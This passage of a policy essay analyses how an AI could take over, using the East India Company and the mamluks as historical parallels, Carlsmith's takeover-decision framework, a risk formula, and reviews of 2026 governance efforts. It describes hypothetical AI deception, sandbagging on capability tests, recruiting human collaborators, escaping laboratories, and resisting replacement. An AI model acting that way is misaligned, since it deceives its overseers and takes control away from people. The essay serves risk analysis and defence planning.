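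Good behaviour would be much stronger evidence of loyalty if the AI thought it could win. If an opportunistic AI behaved well only 30 percent of the time in that situation, seeing good behaviour would raise the probability that an AI was loyal to 77 percent. But nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over, and it might recognise a fake one.

### When an AI would prefer to cooperate

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith published a framework for working out when an AI would choose to attempt a takeover. The AI must first be able to make and carry out complex plans, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to help. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

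If all this is true, the decision depends on five things. A simplified version is that the AI prefers to attempt a takeover if

p(T − I) + (1 − p)F > C

Here p is its chance of success and T is how much it values the world it would control afterwards. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. F is how it values the result of a failed attempt, and C is the best it can expect without trying. As long as T − I is greater than F, this means

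p > (C − F) / (T − I − F)

Suppose T is 100, C is 60, and I and F are both zero. The AI should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60 percent. With only one value changed at a time, the threshold rises to 75 percent if I is 20, to 80 percent if failure is worth −100, or to 90 percent if cooperation is worth 90. If I is 50, a successful takeover is worth less to the AI than cooperation, so it should not try even if it is certain to win.

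Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk, including those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI has little reason to worry about failure. If it has many routes, it can look for one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. A weaker AI might have only a few routes, all of which involve deceiving people or breaking into data centres, and even a fairly crude aversion to those things might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith allows that these factors may not combine so simply.

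Trade was valuable to the Company, and war with Aurangzeb risked all of it, so by this reasoning the Company should have kept cooperating in 1686. But the framework assumes that the weaker party judges its chances fairly well. Temple and colleagues think wishful thinking led the directors to believe reports that Aurangzeb's power was failing. An AI that made the same mistake might attack while people could still defeat it.

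### With or without a hidden plan

An AI preparing a treacherous turn has to hide its intentions, so people who could read its plans would find the attack in them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that needs no such plan. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of this work, that need shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Officials and managers may have a good reason to hand over each task, since competitors who use AI will be faster and cheaper. People could eventually lose the ability to change course, even if no AI deceived anyone or sought power.

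The Company resembles this account in several ways. History Today suggests that the Childs in the 1680s and Clive in 1757 wanted military and commercial dominance rather than direct rule of Bengal, but that dominance led to direct rule. The plot against Siraj was secret, but the plotters had been working on it for weeks, not since the pardon of 1690. The Mughals also knew that the Company might fight them, because it had fought them before.

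Indians also lost influence as the Company came to need them less. Before 1757 it needed the nawab's permission to trade, and it bought Bengal's goods mostly with silver shipped from Europe. After 1765 it could buy them with Bengal's own taxes. The nawab kept his title, and Indian officials went on collecting the revenue until 1772, but the Company had little reason to care what he thought. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people in Bengal, and by many estimates several times that. The Company collected more revenue in 1771 than it had before the famine.

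But gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, need not involve violence. The Company had to win battles, and at Plassey it had to deceive the ruler it was about to overthrow. Its rise is better described as a long period of mostly sincere cooperation, followed by an opportunity it had not planned for but was strong enough to take.

An AI could likewise go years without wanting to take over, then discover that it could. People who examined it for a secret plan before then would find nothing, because it would not have one yet.

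### An insider from the start

The biggest difference between the Company and AI systems is that the Company came from outside, while AI systems are built, trained and deployed by the people they might displace.

This helps people a great deal in some ways. Aurangzeb could fine the Company or expel its staff, but he could not choose its directors or change what they wanted. AI developers can try to shape a system's goals before anyone relies on it, then test it, retrain it or switch it off. Carlsmith also thinks fairly weak AI systems could help people prepare for stronger ones by working on safety research and computer security. The Mughals got some protection from the Europeans they hosted, but that protection did not make them any better at fighting at sea.

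However, an AI can get access much faster than the Company did. The Company settled at Calcutta 82 years after its first ship arrived in India, and took control of Bengal's taxes 75 years after that. A business might give a new AI system access to its email, software and bank accounts in an afternoon. The AI also becomes harder to remove once nobody else in the business remembers how to do its work.

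The slave soldiers of medieval Egypt may be a closer comparison. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as elite soldiers called mamluks. They were loyal to him, and after he died in 1249 they helped defeat a French crusade against Egypt. But his son Turanshah began giving their positions to his own followers. In May 1250 mamluks killed him, and mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

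In Carlsmith's framework, Turanshah had lowered C, the value of continuing to cooperate. The mamluks' training had made them loyal to one master but not to his successor. An AI might likewise serve its developer well until it learned that the developer planned to replace it, and AI companies regularly replace their models.

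## What each explanation implies for risk and defence

The two explanations of European expansion suggest two routes to an AI takeover, one through an overwhelming lead and the other through a smaller lead combined with human help and disunity. One formula covers both routes:

P(takeover) = g + (1 − g) × e × r × d

Here g is the chance that an AI system can win alone. The other three letters describe what happens if it cannot:

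- e is the chance that it still gains a useful lead
- r is the chance that it gets enough human help, given that lead
- d is the chance that people are too divided to stop it, given both the lead and the help

If g is 0.05, e is 0.6, and r and d are both 0.5, the second route adds 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14 percentage points, which brings the total to about 19 percent. These values are only illustrative, but changing them shows which assumptions matter.

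| Change to the starting values | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| AI can never win alone (g = 0) | 15% |
| AI never gets enough human help (r = 0) | 5% |
| Enough help is half as likely (r = 0.25) | 12% |
| Help and disunity are both half as likely (r = d = 0.25) | 9% |
| AI is much more likely to win alone (g = 0.4) | 49% |

With these values, setting g to zero removes only about a fifth of the risk. Someone who rejects the military-superiority explanation might choose zero, but that would be hard to justify from history because an AI's lead could be much wider than any that Europeans had.

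The result depends on recruitment being fairly easy. If an AI had only a 5 percent chance of getting enough help, the total risk would be about 6 percent, and setting g to zero would remove three-quarters of that risk.

Estimating r and d separately would probably understate the risk, because a divided society probably also supplies more collaborators. Suppose people are equally likely to be united or divided when an AI gains its lead. If they are united, the AI has a 20 percent chance of getting enough help and a 20 percent chance of finding enough disunity. If they are divided, each chance is 80 percent. Each chance averages 50 percent, but the chance of getting both is (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2, or 34 percent, rather than the 25 percent that separate estimates would give. The total risk is then 24 percent instead of 19.

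Deference affects when an AI acts, but it is not a third route to takeover. A system that can safely wait will choose a moment when its chances are good.

| | A capability gap is enough | An AI needs help and disunity | An AI defers until it is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at which danger begins | Far above human ability, or enough copies and robots to do without people | A useful lead, which may be modest | Almost any level, since a weak system can already be gaining access |
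| Role of human unity | Important before the gap opens, but of little use afterwards | Can stop the takeover until people lose the means to resist | Hard to achieve while the AI behaves well |
| First visible signs | Sudden gains in research or hacking, perhaps seen only inside one company | Strange job offers, hidden clients, and groups that defend an AI against its owners | Staff who can no longer do the work without AI |
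| Time left to respond | Perhaps days or weeks | Months or years | Years, but nobody knows how many |
| Most useful defence | Slower development and limits on capability | Exposing recruitment and agreeing in advance to respond together | Keeping people and equipment that can replace the AI |

Recruitment takes time and leaves witnesses, whereas an overwhelming lead could open inside a data centre without any outsider noticing.

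### If a capability gap is enough

Defences against a system that could win alone have to work before it exists. The most direct defence is to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies should slow improvements in their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

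A simple example shows why such a short delay could matter. Suppose adequate preparation takes between one and five years, with every length equally likely, and dangerous systems are two years away. People then have a 25 percent chance of being ready in time. If everyone slows down enough to add two years, the chance rises to 75 percent. But the delay doesn't help if nobody uses it to prepare, and it helps much less if a rival keeps going at full speed.

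Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori, who works for the advocacy group ControlAI, had already objected to this kind of plan in response to an earlier essay by Amodei. He argued that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, and that restricting its deployment is not enough.

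If a gap in capability is enough for an AI to take over, Amadori is right. A system that has never been released to customers can still escape the laboratory or improve itself there, since the laboratory already has the computers it needs. Withholding the system could even widen the gap, because nobody outside the company could use a similar one for defence. If an AI needs human help to take over, Musk's version is more persuasive, because a system with few users has fewer opportunities to recruit people or make them dependent on it.

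Limits on capability also require a choice of what to measure. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for developers whose computing power exceeds a threshold. It wanted to replace the threshold eventually with a test of capability, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That is a good reason not to rely on computing power for long. But a regulator can count chips before training begins, and it can test a model's capability only once the model exists. A model that was waiting for a chance to take power might also deliberately do badly on the test. Using both limits would be safer than using either alone.

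### If an AI needs help and disunity

If an AI needs human collaborators to take over, people have more opportunities to interfere, because any recruit might refuse or report it. Websites that let software hire people could be required to verify who controls each account and tell workers when the client is an AI agent. Banks already have to identify their customers, and the same rule would be useful for companies that rent out computers or laboratory equipment. These rules would not stop an AI that had a willing human to sign for it, but they would put that person's name and address on record.

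Laws could deter people who know they are helping an AI. Existing laws against hacking and fraud cover much of what an AI might ask people to do, but they leave gaps. In many common-law countries, for example, conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. An AI system is not legally a person, so someone who plotted only with an AI might not be breaking the law until he committed some other crime. A new offence could cover anyone who knowingly helps an AI escape its owner's control or gain power over a government or army. It should also cover people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

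A law against helping an AI take over would deter people most while the AI seemed likely to lose, because a helper who expected it to win would also expect never to face trial. Governments therefore need to pass the law, and people need to know about it, before any AI looks likely to win.

The penalties should also leave helpers a way out. A bookkeeper who discovers after a year that her employer is an AI will be reluctant to tell the police if she expects 20 years in prison. Immunity for people who report promptly would lead some of the AI's most useful helpers to give valuable evidence against it. The AI would also take a greater risk in relying on any other helper.

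Shared incident reports would stop an AI from using the same trick on one victim after another, as the Spaniards did in Mexico and Peru. Anthropic's June proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident to a government agency, which is slow for an attack by software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated over several days, so a report on the fifteenth day would have described an attack that was already over. An early warning of a few lines, followed by the full report, would be more useful to the next target.

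Commitments to respond jointly would help parties in the position of the ten rulers, who did not fight when each was only 75 percent sure that any other would. A treaty that raised this to 85 percent would bring the chance of all nine others fighting to about 23 percent, easily enough to make fighting worthwhile. The treaty would have to specify what each party will do, such as stopping chip deliveries or disconnecting data centres, and set a trigger that engineers can check. Governments could argue for weeks about whether they faced a "serious loss of control", but they could establish fairly quickly whether a model was running on computers its developer did not own.

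### Measures that help either way, and measures that conflict

Good computer security helps under both explanations, because it makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to other machines or for a human collaborator to let it out. Outside inspectors could notice a sudden rise in capability or an employee who was acting for a model. Keeping people who can run power grids, banks and armies without AI would also help. They would make it safer to switch off a weaker system, though they could not defeat an overwhelmingly capable one.

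Other measures reduce the danger from one route and increase it from the other. Suppose the democracies slow down together and tighten their controls on chip exports so that China cannot catch up. Suppose also that this halves g from 0.05 to 0.025, but the quarrel with China raises d from 0.5 to 0.6. The total risk rises slightly, from 19 to 20 percent. If g had started at 0.4, the same policy would halve it to 0.2, and the total would fall from 49 to 34 percent. Two people who agree on the policy's effects could still disagree about whether to adopt it if they differ on how likely an AI is to win alone.

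Central control creates a similar conflict. A single international body in charge of all advanced AI could act without waiting for dozens of governments, which might reduce d from 0.5 to 0.2. But an AI that took over the body would control everything the body ran. With the other starting values unchanged, the body would make people safer only if this danger added less than about 9 percentage points to g.

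Governments could get some of the benefits of unity without a central authority by adopting the same rules and triggers for action, while each kept its own inspectors and its own power to cut off supplies. This would be slower than central control, and the inspectors could still share a weakness if they all relied on the same AI model.

### Amodei's proposals and the staff letter

Amodei's essay, published in September 2026, contains three proposals. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

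The evaluators are useful under either explanation. They could spot a dangerous gap before the public did, and an AI would have to deceive or recruit them as well as the company's staff. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would adopt them too. But evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else has to be willing to stop the training run.

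Coordination among companies would do more than the other proposals to keep a gap from opening. However, competitors that agree to limit what they make may break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. He wants companies to begin with voluntary standards because legislation takes time and, by his estimate, there is little time available. The Indian Express reports his warning that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI could run on such a network, and its developer could not switch the network off.

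Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown may still be a good idea, but the companies would be setting limits that affect their own profits, and they would have strong reasons to choose ones that suit the leader.

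The US and China, the two governments most needed for global coordination, have both resisted it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on the chips China can buy. His plan could therefore create divisions that an AI in need of allies would exploit.

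In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum, and objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example. If a capability gap is enough for a takeover, this objection is serious, because even a careful leading company might open the gap. The objection is weaker if an AI would need human help, because habits that spread from one company to its rivals could make it harder for an AI to recruit people at all of them.

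The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" cannot bind any company, so it will not slow development unless managers act on it. But it could make takeover through local collaboration harder. For now, both AI systems and ambitious executives need employees' cooperation, and an employee who knows that colleagues share her concerns is more likely to refuse an order or report a problem.

### The US–China dialogue

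In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if AI agents broke into sensitive systems in one country, it is unclear how the other could show that it had not ordered an attack. An AI that wanted the two states to fight each other could exploit that uncertainty, so a working channel would directly reduce d.

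Agreeing on an AI incident channel was easier than making it work will be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. They also need to decide who answers the channel, which matters a great deal if an AI can imitate an official's voice or writing.

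Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

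Keeping humans involved would let soldiers continue to refuse orders, but it protects less if they don't have time to consider each decision. An officer who approves a hundred strikes an hour can't properly judge each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The talks have done nothing to limit how capable AI becomes. The Straits Times reports that Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

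### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended intrusions, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

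By early December the companies were still putting the accord into effect. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for the board committees to meet by then. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

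If the companies carry out these plans, the accord will make it harder for a model to break into other systems or hide its abilities. But nothing in the four layers slows development, so a company could pass every audit and still open a gap as fast as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single method of testing. This avoids a single point of failure but lets each company look for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's June proposal included a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this.

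The accord does little about disunity. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may help them trust one another. The four layers do not cover how the other five companies would respond if an auditor found that one had lost control of a model.
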